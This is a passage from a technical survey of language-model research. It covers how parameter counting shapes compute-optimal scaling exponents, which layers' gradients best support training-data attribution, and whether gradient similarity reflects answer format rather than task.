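| 10.3 million | 10.3 million | 50% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18.1% | 0.61 |
| 1.58 billion | 55 million | 3.4% | 0.53 |

On logarithmic axes, the relation between compute and the best non-embedding size is therefore a curve, not the straight line of a power law. The curve is steep for small models and close to its final slope above a billion parameters. Fitting a straight line to it gives an average slope that depends on which model sizes were trained.

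Pearce and Song then simulated what Kaplan and colleagues would have seen if Chinchilla's formula were true. They generated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion without embeddings, picked the best model at each level of compute and fitted a power law. The constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues gave an exponent of 0.74. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants from the original Chinchilla runs, which raised the exponent to 0.78. When the count includes every parameter, the two sets of constants imply exponents of 0.46 and 0.51.

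The simulation extrapolates the formula far below the range of its data, since the smallest simulated model has about a hundredth as many total parameters as the smallest model in the Chinchilla study. Pearce and Song supplied some of the missing evidence by training five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when embeddings were counted and 0.74 when they were not. With all parameters counted, the exponent ranged only from 0.46 to 0.58 across different learning-rate schemes.

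Excluding embedding parameters also helps explain a second disagreement about how quickly loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057, while Chinchilla reported 0.155 to 0.178. Refitting the simulated data without embeddings, and without the unavoidable loss E that Kaplan's formula also lacked, gave 0.066 to 0.069.

### The last layer, warmup and tuning

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, studied the same problem at the same time, mostly through experiments. They imitated the 2020 training setup and then corrected one feature after another, in more than 900 runs on two datasets. Each row below keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay.

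| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer, the unembedding, multiplies every final vector by a whole matrix, whereas looking up a row of the embedding table takes almost no compute. Ignoring the unembedding understated the size and compute of the larger models by about 10% and those of the smallest by about 90%. Porian and colleagues still leave out the input embedding table, but their correction is nearly the same size as Pearce and Song's because each adds back one matrix with the dimensions of the vocabulary and the model's width. Pearce and Song include embeddings because these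 hold learned information about language, while Porian and colleagues include the unembedding because it uses compute.

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model for the same 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, this was at least as long as the optimal training run. Because these models needed extra tokens just to finish warmup, the best choice at small compute budgets seemed to be a small model trained on a lot of text. The optimal model size therefore appeared to grow more steeply with compute than it does. Porian and colleagues instead warmed up each model for as many tokens as it had parameters.

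Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implied that matching the learning rate decay to each run would correct the exponent, but doing so lowered it by only 0.03. The last row of the table is stronger evidence against their explanation, because those runs used a constant learning rate and still gave an exponent close to 0.50.

Counting the last layer accounts for 38% to 48% of the total fall in the exponent, depending on the dataset. These shares can depend on the order in which the corrections are made, and the table shows only one order. One further experiment allows a partial check. It used tuned optimiser settings but kept the original warmup and count, and the exponent on RefinedWeb was 0.717. Tuning therefore lowers the exponent by 0.12 when it is the first correction and by about 0.10 when the count and warmup have already been fixed, so order made little difference here.

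### How far the two accounts agree

Both papers identify the uncounted vocabulary parameters as the largest single cause and find that the learning-rate schedule matters little. They differ on how much other causes contribute. Dropping the embeddings raised the exponent by 0.25 to 0.28 in Pearce and Song's analyses, while counting the last layer lowered it by only 0.13 to 0.17 in Porian and colleagues' runs.

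The papers differ partly because they set out to explain different values. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88 with a fixed batch size (the amount of text per training step), then adjusted it to 0.73 by estimating the compute that smaller batches would have needed. Porian and colleagues start near the raw value, while Pearce and Song explain the adjusted one. The two papers still disagree somewhat about the adjusted value. Porian and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.72 and 0.50 to the count and the warmup together, while Pearce and Song attribute almost all of it to the count.

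Pearce and Song call the two sets of findings complementary and accept that other differences between the original studies probably had smaller effects. Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song's paper missed the warmup problem and that its training runs used about a thousandth of the compute. Porian and colleagues' runs are better evidence of what happened in 2020 because they were similar in scale to the originals. Pearce and Song's five models are a cleaner test of excluding embedding parameters, since nothing else changed between the two analyses.

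For someone planning a compute budget, whether to count embedding parameters is what Del Giudice and Gangestad would call a Type N decision, where one option is better justified. The unembedding uses compute, so leaving it out distorts the answer. Leaving out the embeddings made more sense for the question Kaplan and colleagues used to justify it, which was whether a model's shape matters apart from its size.

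### Where the question stands in 2026

Later work clarified which counting errors distort the fitted scaling law. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same architectures. Switching between the counts barely affected the results. If every count is wrong by the same factor, the constant A in the loss formula absorbs the error and α stays the same. Adding a fixed number c to every count does change α, because it multiplies the slope on logarithmic axes by N/(N + c), which varies with N. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied c between about −40 million and +40 million, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

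Excluding parameters therefore distorts the scaling exponent when the excluded share varies with model size, but not when it is constant. Interpretability researchers who compare small and large models face the same problem, because the vocabulary matrices make up a much larger share of the small ones.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced both historical results with two-layer transformers. The exponent for model size was 0.742 without embeddings. With them, the exponents for model size and amount of text were nearly equal, at a ratio of 0.94. Neither result required a change to the learning-rate schedule. This supports Pearce and Song, but two-layer models are a favourable test because, assuming GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a single vocabulary table would have more weights than the two layers combined at every width in the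 experiment. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the learning rate and other factors may matter more in deeper models. They also found an exponent of about 0.42 under a different scheme for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, so 0.50 is not universal either.

Researchers still count parameters both ways. Pearce and Song recommend using total parameters and total compute. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) excluded embeddings from model size when they trained about 1,000 models to fit a new scaling law, Farseer. Of the 51 papers that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting*, 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or training compute.

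Much of the current argument is about how scaling laws are fitted rather than how parameters are counted. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines biases in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that when all runs use the same ratio of training text to parameters, researchers can barely separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of text. Small changes in the training recipe can then change the fitted constants substantially. The Chinchilla runs covered a wide range of ratios and pass the paper's test.

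In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) question Chinchilla's formula, which adds the errors from model size and amount of training text as if they were independent. It predicts poorly for small models trained on a lot of text and large models trained on little. Raising the sum of the two errors to a fitted power restores an interaction from the 2020 formula and cuts prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. At the largest current budgets, the new formula and Chinchilla's differ a hundredfold in how much text they recommend per parameter.

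## Which layers to use when tracing behaviour to training data

Training data attribution estimates which training examples made a model behave as it does. Developers use it to find mislabelled or harmful data, and interpretability researchers use it to tell whether an answer repeats a training passage or draws on something more general. Most methods compare the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the output being studied. In a large model, researchers usually compare only part of each gradient and disagree about which part. The last layer was the usual choice until Yeh and colleagues found in 2022 that the first layer worked much better. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, reported that early and middle attention layers are often better still, and that the best layer also depends on how one combines the scores.

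### Influence functions and TracIn

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if its training data contained one more example. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N examples. Now add an example z to that average with a small weight ε, and let the parameters settle at the new minimum. Grosse and colleagues give the rate at which the parameters move as ε rises from zero:

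dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the parameters move further in directions where the loss is flat. Let q be the query, meaning the output that the researcher wants to explain. By the chain rule, the loss on q changes at the rate

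I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

Adding one copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, so it should change the loss on q by about I/N, and removing z should change it by about −I/N. Published scores often have the opposite sign, so a high score means the example helps with the query.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 1.2 billion parameters it would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues avoid this with a layer-by-layer approximation, EK-FAC, which breaks each layer's part of the Hessian into small factors. A more basic problem is that the formula assumes training stopped at a unique minimum, which is rarely true of large networks. Several earlier studies found that influence functions poorly predict the results of real retraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as estimates of a more local change,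 in which the model learns z while staying close to its final state.

TracIn drops the Hessian altogether. It takes the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, the first-order estimate of how far a training step on z lowers the loss on q, and adds this up over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ_c η_c ⟨∇L(z, θ_c), ∇L(q, θ_c)⟩

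With one checkpoint and no learning rate, this is the plain dot product of two gradients. DataInf, a third method, keeps an approximate Hessian correction. It inverts one matrix per training example and averages the results, which takes much less compute than inverting the average matrix. Its error is smaller when there are fewer parameters, so it suits models trained with LoRA adapters.

### What a subset of layers can miss

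TracIn, DataInf and EK-FAC scores are all sums over layers, so a researcher can compute them for any subset of layers. Grosse and colleagues, who used only MLP parameters, found that the layers contributed about equally to influence on average. However, the lowest and highest layers gave high scores to training passages that shared wording with the query, while the middle layers gave high scores to passages related to it more abstractly. A researcher who uses only the last layer could therefore conclude that a model is matching words when scores from the middle layers would suggest something more general.

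Sometimes the research question determines which parameters to include. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, wanted to know which training texts produce induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it last time. They restricted the gradients and the Hessian to the parameters of one head, and replaced the loss on the query with a measure of how well the head does this copying. The top-scoring texts, such as LaTeX and XML, were full of repetition. Chen and colleagues then retrained four small models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the top-scoring texts, at most 10% of the data, made the heads appear later, and repeating those texts made them appear sooner. Removing or repeating random texts had almost no effect.

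Here the restriction follows from the claim, so Del Giudice and Gangestad would call it a Type N decision. It still misses some of a training text's influence, because the text can also change a head's behaviour by changing the earlier layers that supply its input. For a claim about the model's output as a whole, no subset of parameters is an obvious choice.

### The case for the first layer

Before 2022, researchers who could not feasibly use the whole gradient usually used only the last layer. Yeh and colleagues noted that papers did not always state this choice, and that readers often had to find it in the code. They argued that the last layer was a poor choice because of what they named the cancellation effect, in which the examples' gradients for some parameters are large but mostly cancel, so those parameters hardly change. The biases in their small news classifier are an example. Such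 parameters still contribute a large amount to every example's score, which makes it harder to tell the important examples from the rest.

They measured this with a ratio. For a set of weights W,

C(W) = Σ_c G_c / Σ_c ‖W_{c+1} − W_c‖, with G_c = Σ_i η_c ‖∇_W L(z_i, θ_c)‖

The numerator sums how strongly each example pulls on W, and the denominator sums how far W moves between checkpoints. In the news classifier, the ratio was about 6.6 times as high for the biases as for the other weights. Leaving out the biases improved the TracIn scores considerably.

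They measured improvement with a deletion test. In the toxicity experiment, for example, they took 40 comments and, for each one, removed the 10 training examples with the highest scores, then 20, and so on up to 100. After each removal they retrained the model and recorded the change in the probability it gave to the correct label. Removing helpful examples should lower that probability, and removing the examples with the most negative scores, which they also tested, should raise it. They ran each retraining ten times, for a total of 8,000 training runs per attribution method, which helps to explain why most of the models were small.

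For the news classifier, they compared all the layers:

| Layer used for TracIn | Cancellation ratio | Average gradient cosine between examples | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | 0.035 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | 0.075 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.21 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
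| Last | 2,966 | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | not given | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Using the embeddings alone worked about as well as using all the layers. Using only the last layer worked badly, and removing the training examples it identified as harmful made the model slightly worse. Different examples also had more similar gradients in the later layers, which Yeh and colleagues attribute to those layers containing logic that many examples share.

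Yeh and colleagues' word-embedding method, TracIn-WE, takes little compute because only words that occur in both texts contribute to its score, but this means it might merely be counting shared words. To show that the gradients also reflect context, they compared sentences containing "not". The gradients for this word had a similarity of 0.34 between two sentences that used it to express dislike, but −0.05 when one of the sentences used it in "not only". The method can still compare texts with no words in common, because every text has start and end markers.

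On BERT models, which are small transformers that classify text, the embeddings worked much better than the last layer. In the toxicity data, removing the helpful examples changed the probability of the correct label by −0.100 with TracIn-WE, which uses the embeddings, and by −0.013 with the last layer. A cruder score based on word overlap, with no gradients from inside the network, reached −0.067, so much of the advantage on this dataset could come from shared words. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, shared words cannot explain the result, because the word-overlap score reached only −0.004, compared with −0.198 for a version of TracIn-WE that keeps the ten words with the largest gradients.

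There is therefore good evidence that the first layer works better than the last, at least for classifiers. The evidence that it is the best of all the layers is much weaker, since it comes from a single four-layer network. In the BERT experiments, Yeh and colleagues compared the embeddings with the last layer but did not test the layers in between. They also cautioned that their finding about the last layer might not apply to models that generate text.

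### A test with mislabelled data

Vitel and Chhabra tested the layers in between. They used eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging sentiment or recognising paraphrases, and flipped 20% of the training labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters), Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on up to 4,500 examples from each dataset. They scored every training example by its average influence on 500 validation examples, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, and retrained the model on the rest. They then measured accuracy on separate test examples, over ten random seeds.

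Random removal and a perfect filter set the upper and lower limits for this design. Removing 30% of the examples at random leaves the share of wrong labels at about 20%. A perfect filter removes every wrong label and enough correct ones to reach 30%.

They divided each model into its word embeddings, four equal groups of attention layers, and the classification head (the last layer). They scored each part with TracIn, cosine similarity and DataInf, except that DataInf was too computationally demanding to run on the embeddings. The figures below are for TracIn, which Yeh and colleagues had used, and show how often each part beat the others on the same dataset and seed.

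| Part of the model | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, ten words with largest gradients | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Embeddings, all words | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First quarter of attention layers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
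| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Despite the paper's title, the embeddings beat the classification head in all four models. They were the best choice for RoBERTa, but early attention layers did better on Mistral and the second quarter of the layers did better on Qwen, so the idea that embeddings are always best did not hold up. The ten-word version that Yeh and colleagues proposed still performed nearly as well as the best layers in every model except Qwen.

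Including the other two methods in the comparison strengthens the case for attention layers. The best results on Mistral came from DataInf on layers 8 to 15, followed by DataInf on layers 0 to 7. On Qwen, the best results came from cosine similarity on layers 7 to 13 and DataInf on the first two quarters of the layers. On RoBERTa, the best layer depended heavily on the method. TracIn worked best on the embeddings, at the bottom of the network, while DataInf worked best on layers 18 to 23, the last quarter.

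On Llama, no layer or method clearly beat removing examples at random. Vitel and Chhabra tried 66 combinations of methods, layers and ways of combining scores. The best had a win rate of 0.65, against 0.64 for random removal. Many mislabelled examples received some of the highest scores instead of the lowest, so the filter kept them.

In a follow-up, Vitel and Chhabra looked at single adapter matrices and chose the two that had detected the most wrong labels. These matrices, in layers 8 and 9, did beat random removal when used with cosine similarity and a voting rule (p < 0.01). But the researchers chose them using the same datasets, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

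### Two differences between the studies

The two studies also differ in which parameters training could change. Vitel and Chhabra fine-tuned through LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices and froze the word embeddings, so their embedding scores measure the effect of updates that never happened. The gradients of frozen embeddings can still be useful, because they pass through all the layers that training did change. Yeh and colleagues also froze the embeddings in one experiment, on texts with little word overlap, and TracIn-WE still beat the last layer.

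The studies also differ in which parts of the model they include. "Attention layers" here means adapters on two of the four attention matrices, and the comparison includes no MLPs. Grosse and colleagues used only MLPs, so neither study shows whether attention or MLP gradients are more informative.

### Whether cancellation predicts the best layer

Vitel and Chhabra agreed that the embeddings have the least cancellation. For Mistral, the average ratio was 3.5 in the embeddings and between 15 and 21 everywhere else. But lower ratios did not reliably go with higher accuracy after filtering, although they should if cancellation is what spoils the scores. The rank correlations between the two ranged from −0.4 to 0.3, and on Llama and Mistral nearly all were too small to distinguish from zero. The share of wrong labels among the removed examples was a much better guide to accuracy, with correlations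 of 0.4 to 0.7 when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores.

They measured the ratio at only one checkpoint, because following it through training would have required processing one example at a time. Yeh and colleagues had summed it over checkpoints, so this does not exactly test their original measure. The strongest correlations in the expected direction, −0.3 to −0.4, came from word-embedding scores on RoBERTa, the model closest to those Yeh and colleagues used. Cancellation may matter in small models but not in larger ones.

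Vitel and Chhabra also give a theoretical counterexample, which a small numerical case can illustrate. A model has two parameters and two training examples, one labelled correctly and one mislabelled. On the first parameter, the correct example has a gradient of 2 and the mislabelled one has a gradient of −1. On the second, their gradients are 3 and −3, which cancel completely. If a validation example has a gradient of 1 on both parameters, the first parameter alone gives scores of 2 and −1, a gap of 3. Both parameters together give 2 + 3 = 5 and −1 − 3 = −4, a gap of 9. Adding the second parameter makes the two examples easier to tell apart because gradients that cancel point in opposite directions.

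The theorem shows that some validation example like this exists, not that most are like it. If this example's gradient on the second parameter were −0.5, both scores would be the same, 0.5. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that such cases occur. The counterexample shows that high-cancellation weights don't always do harm, but Yeh and colleagues had claimed only that such weights may be a poor choice.

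### Voting instead of averaging

To give each training example a single score, researchers have to combine its influence on hundreds of validation examples, often across several layers too. They usually take the average. Suppose a mislabelled example scores −2, −2, −2 and +9 on four validation examples, and a correctly labelled one scores 0.5 on each. The averages are 0.75 and 0.5, so a filter that removes the example with the lower average would discard the correct one, even though the mislabelled one scored lower on three of the four validation examples.

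Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives. The first, Rank, orders the training examples separately for each combination of validation example and layer, then adds up their ranks. The second, Vote, uses the same combinations. For each one, it gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next lowest and so on down to zero, and the filter removes the examples with the most votes overall. The main experiments used k = 30. Both methods also ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong.

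On Mistral, voting raised TracIn on the classification head from rank 12 to rank 1. Averaging their reported accuracies over the eight datasets shows how much the choice of layer mattered before and after:

| Layers used for TracIn on Mistral 7B | Test accuracy with averaging | Test accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Layers 0–7 | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Layers 8–15 | 73.3% | 78.2% |
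| Layers 16–23 | 70.8% | 77.7% |
| Layers 24–31 | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Classification head | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| All | 70.2% | 78.3% |

For comparison, random removal gave 73.6% and a perfect filter 81.9%. With averaging, the best single part of the model beat the worst by 5 percentage points, and four of the six parts did worse than random removal. With voting, the gap shrank to 1 point, every part clearly beat random removal, and the embeddings no longer beat the last layer. Much of the apparent difference between layers therefore came from how much averaging degraded each layer's scores.

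The row for all layers fits this explanation. With averaging, using every layer was no better than using the classification head alone, and accuracies were similar on each dataset. The head's gradients are probably so large that they dominate the sum. Voting removes this advantage because it uses only the order of the scores.

Factors other than layers also contributed to the improvement. The classification head is a single part of the model, so voting had little to combine across layers and mainly changed how the method combined validation examples. Dropping the validation examples that the model got wrong may also have helped.

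Voting also doesn't help everywhere. On RoBERTa it raised TracIn on the classification head from rank 10 to rank 2, but on Llama the head stayed in the bottom group and the embeddings kept their lead. Voting also made cosine similarity worse on most parts of Mistral. Cosine similarity already removes the effect of gradient size, so it may benefit less from a method that uses only ranks.

A researcher who had tried only TracIn with averaging on Mistral would have had good reason to reject the last layer, while one who had tried only voting would have seen no reason to. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick an attribution method that supports a desired claim after others have failed to. Researchers could choose layers and voting rules in the same way, and Gelman and Loken's point about forking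 paths is that this can happen without bad faith.

### What finding mislabelled data measures

Yeh and colleagues asked which training examples had affected the model's answer to one input, whereas Vitel and Chhabra asked which examples to discard to improve overall accuracy. A method can do well on the second question without measuring influence. For instance, it could discard the examples with the highest loss, since a wrong label often produces a high loss. Conversely, an accurate influence score should sometimes rate a mislabelled example as helpful, because a wrong label can push the model towards the right answer on another input.

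Yeh and colleagues considered detecting mislabelled data as a test but preferred deletion, which they thought was closer to the meaning of influence. Vitel and Chhabra counted wrong labels and also retrained the model without the low-scoring examples. Their retraining measures how removing up to 1,350 examples at once affects average accuracy, but it gives little evidence about whether the score for any one example and query is right.

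The best layers also changed when Vitel and Chhabra changed the task. Using Qwen and Mistral, they took correctly labelled grammar and maths exercises and checked whether the highest-scoring training examples were the same type as the test exercise. Early layers did poorly, and the best results generally came from layers 20 to 24. In Mistral, these layers are in the third quarter of the network, which had done badly with mislabelled data. This test has its own weakness, since two exercises can be the same type without one having influenced the other.

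Middle layers did well in a third setting, selecting fine-tuning data. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, looked for the layer whose gradients were large but changed little when they reworded an example without changing its content. They always chose a layer near the middle, between 12 and 16 out of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and between 18 and 23 out of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Data selected with that one layer gave better average results than data selected with all layers, whether by TracIn or by LESS, Xia and colleagues' method. Averaging the similarities from three or five layers instead of one added at most 0.22 percentage points. Gu and colleagues chose the layer for its stability and did not compare the accuracy of every layer, so a different one might have done better.

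### Checking scores against retrained models

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is a more direct test of influence. The researcher trains many models, each on a different subset of the training data, and records each model's loss on a query. The attribution method predicts each loss by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. It is 1 if the method ranks all the models correctly and about 0 if its scores are uninformative.

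Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods this way in *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and averaged the results over 50 queries and 400 retrained models.

| Method | How it estimates influence | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
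| EK-FAC | Influence function at one checkpoint | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function at one checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC predicts the retrained models' results almost perfectly, while methods that use a single checkpoint do far worse. EK-FAC's predictions had an ordinary correlation of 0.295 with the real results, so they account for about 9% of the variation. The comparison did not include TracIn or DataInf, but Vitel and Chhabra also computed the scores for those methods from a single checkpoint. The debate about layers has therefore been about improving scores that may capture only a small part of the effect of training data, whichever layers they use.

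MAGIC avoids the choice of layers because it calculates how the query's loss depends on each training example through every parameter that training changed. It takes more compute and requires control of the training run or access to its intermediate states, so it can't be used on the original training of most published models. It can still handle fine-tuning at a useful scale. Quirke and colleagues applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored highest raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens.

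Quirke and colleagues did not compare layers, but doing so with their setup would take little extra compute. The same 400 retrained models can be reused whichever layers the attribution method uses, and the library stores gradients separately for each weight matrix. A researcher could therefore compute an LDS for the embeddings, the MLPs, the middle layers or any other subset without training another model.

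## Comparing gradients with embeddings or experts left out

Attribution methods use gradient similarity to rank training examples. Some researchers also argue that if two kinds of text have similar gradients, the model is using related skills on both. Kim and colleagues tested this idea and found that similar gradients mostly reflect a shared answer format, while a shared task has almost no effect. Their calculation left out the embedding table and the unembedding. In mixture-of-experts models, researchers must also decide whether to include the experts, and there is much less evidence about the effect of that choice.

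### Separating the task from the answer format

Task and format usually go together. Many tests of factual knowledge are multiple choice, for example, so similar gradients on two such tests could come from the knowledge or from the lettered options. Kim and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the same questions in different formats. They took five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school maths, science and the output of short programs, and gave each one seven answer formats in three classes:

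- a binary judgement (True/False or Yes/No)
- a choice between four options (labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4)
- a short record in JSON, a data notation that uses brackets and quotation marks

This produced 35 datasets. For each of 64 examples per dataset, the gradient of the loss on the answer was computed and compressed to 16,384 numbers. The cosines between the gradients of each pair of datasets were then averaged, and the averages were corrected for noise.

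| What two datasets share | Pairs of datasets | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Class of format, but not task | 210 | about 0.4 |
| Task, but not class of format | 70 | about 0.0 |
| Neither | 280 | −0.001 on average |

The pairs that share neither show how far a value can be from zero by chance. Their values had a standard deviation of 0.008, so Kim and colleagues treat anything within 0.02 of zero as no alignment.

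The first two results are averages over eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Format also came out ahead throughout training, from a checkpoint trained on 1 billion tokens to finished chat models. All the questions were in English, and the format class contained only JSON.

### The correction for noisy gradients

Two examples from the same dataset can have very different gradients, because each question has its own content. This lowers the average cosine between two datasets even if they push the model in the same overall direction. Kim and colleagues therefore describe each gradient, scaled to length 1, as

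g = √c μ + √(1 − c) η

Here μ is the direction that the dataset's examples have in common, η is noise specific to one example, and c is the average cosine between different examples in the dataset. If the noise is independent, it cancels on average when one compares dataset A with dataset B, which leaves

average cosine = √(c_A c_B) cos(μ_A, μ_B)

Dividing the measured average by √(c_A c_B) gives the cosine between the two common directions. For example, if c_A is 0.25, c_B is 0.16 and the measured average is 0.08, the divisor is √0.04 = 0.2 and the corrected cosine is 0.4. This corrected value describes how similar the two datasets are overall, and any two individual examples may be much less similar.

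The noise may not be fully independent when two datasets contain the same questions in different formats. A question should resemble its own rewritten version more than it resembles other questions, which would raise the figure for a shared task, but that figure is still close to zero.

### What LESS selected

Xia and colleagues say their data-selection method, LESS, goes "beyond surface form cues" to find examples that need the right kind of reasoning. In one of their examples, the target was a Bengali question from TyDiQA, a multilingual reading comprehension test. Methods based on word counts or on the model's internal vectors picked other Bengali texts, whereas LESS picked an English question about a passage. This fits their interpretation, but the match could also come from the format, since TyDiQA's answers are short excerpts from a passage and the English example probably had a short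 answer too.

Kim and colleagues checked the data that LESS selected for three benchmarks. Each selection contained 13,533 examples, the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000. They labelled every selected example by answer format and compared each format's share of the selection with its share of the pool. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Target | Target's answer format | Share of pool | Over-selection | Share of selection |
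|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | about 3% |
| BBH | Reasoning, then answer | 3.2% | 2.4 times | about 8% |
| TyDiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | about 48% |

LESS over-selected each target's own format, but letter answers still made up only about 3% of the data it selected for MMLU. It selected them at 3.7 times the base rate of 5%, or fewer than a fifth of those available. Answer length may have mattered more. Long free-form answers made up 68% of the pool but only about 14% of the MMLU selection, because LESS selected them at 0.2 times the base rate.

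The labels came from simple rules that agreed with hand labels on 27 of 30 examples but missed many worked-out answers. When Kim and colleagues counted every example from a source of such answers as reasoning, the over-selection for BBH fell from 2.4 times to 1.7 times.

Training on the data LESS selects can still improve benchmark scores. A Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.2% on MMLU after training on LESS's selection and 46.5% after training on a random one. Kim and colleagues accept these gains and point out that matching the format can itself raise a benchmark score. They dispute only the explanation that the gradients identify a skill.

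### Putting the embeddings back

Kim and colleagues left out the two vocabulary tables to avoid effects from shared answer tokens, and they report no results with the tables included. The LESS selections do not provide this comparison either, because LESS uses only adapter gradients.

Leaving out the embedding tables removes only part of the vocabulary's effect. For a matrix with input x and a backpropagated signal δ at its output, the gradient is δxᵀ, so the dot product of two such gradients is (x · x′)(δ · δ′). In the first layer, x comes directly from a token's embedding, so two texts that share a token also share that input. In the last layer, δ has just come back through the unembedding, so two examples with the same answer token tend to have similar signals. Alignment was high throughout each class of format, including between formats with different labels, such as A–D and 1–4, which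 is stronger evidence against a pure vocabulary effect. Two thirds of the 210 pairs that share only a class of format use different labels.

Other work also finds traces of surface form in gradients without embeddings. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed TrackStar to search pretraining data for the passages behind a model's factual answers. They report using all parameters except the token embeddings, but all 65,536 numbers in the compressed gradient come from the attention and MLP blocks, so the method seems to omit any separate unembedding too. Many of the top passages still only matched the question's template. Reducing the weight of gradient directions common to the task's questions raised the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten passages from 0.406 to 0.496.

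Some evidence also supports keeping the unembedding. *LESSER* (2026) selects data using only gradients from the output layer. With Llama-2-7B, it did almost exactly as well as LESS on a maths benchmark and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, its higher-ranked examples tended to reduce the loss more, although the relationship was somewhat weaker than for LESS. The methods also differ in their checkpoints, since LESS uses four from warm-up training and LESSER uses only the base model. Still, the unembedding, which Kim and colleagues left out, clearly contains information useful for selecting data.

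Including the unembedding would probably strengthen the effect of format, but by how much depends on the model's predicted probabilities. At each answer position, the gradient for a token's row of the unembedding is the final vector multiplied by an error, which is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. If two multiple-choice questions have the same final vector, of length 1, the dot product of their unembedding gradients equals the dot product of their errors. The last column below averages over all combinations of correct letters, each equally likely.

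| Probability of each letter, A to D | Probability of one other token | Same correct letter | Different correct letters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

If the model already predicts a letter but can't tell which one is correct, the shared vocabulary adds nothing to the similarity on average. If it predicts some other kind of answer, training on either question makes letters more likely, so the similarity rises. The effect should therefore be largest in models that haven't learned the format yet. A shared task would contribute less, because "B", "True" and a JSON bracket have different rows in the unembedding.

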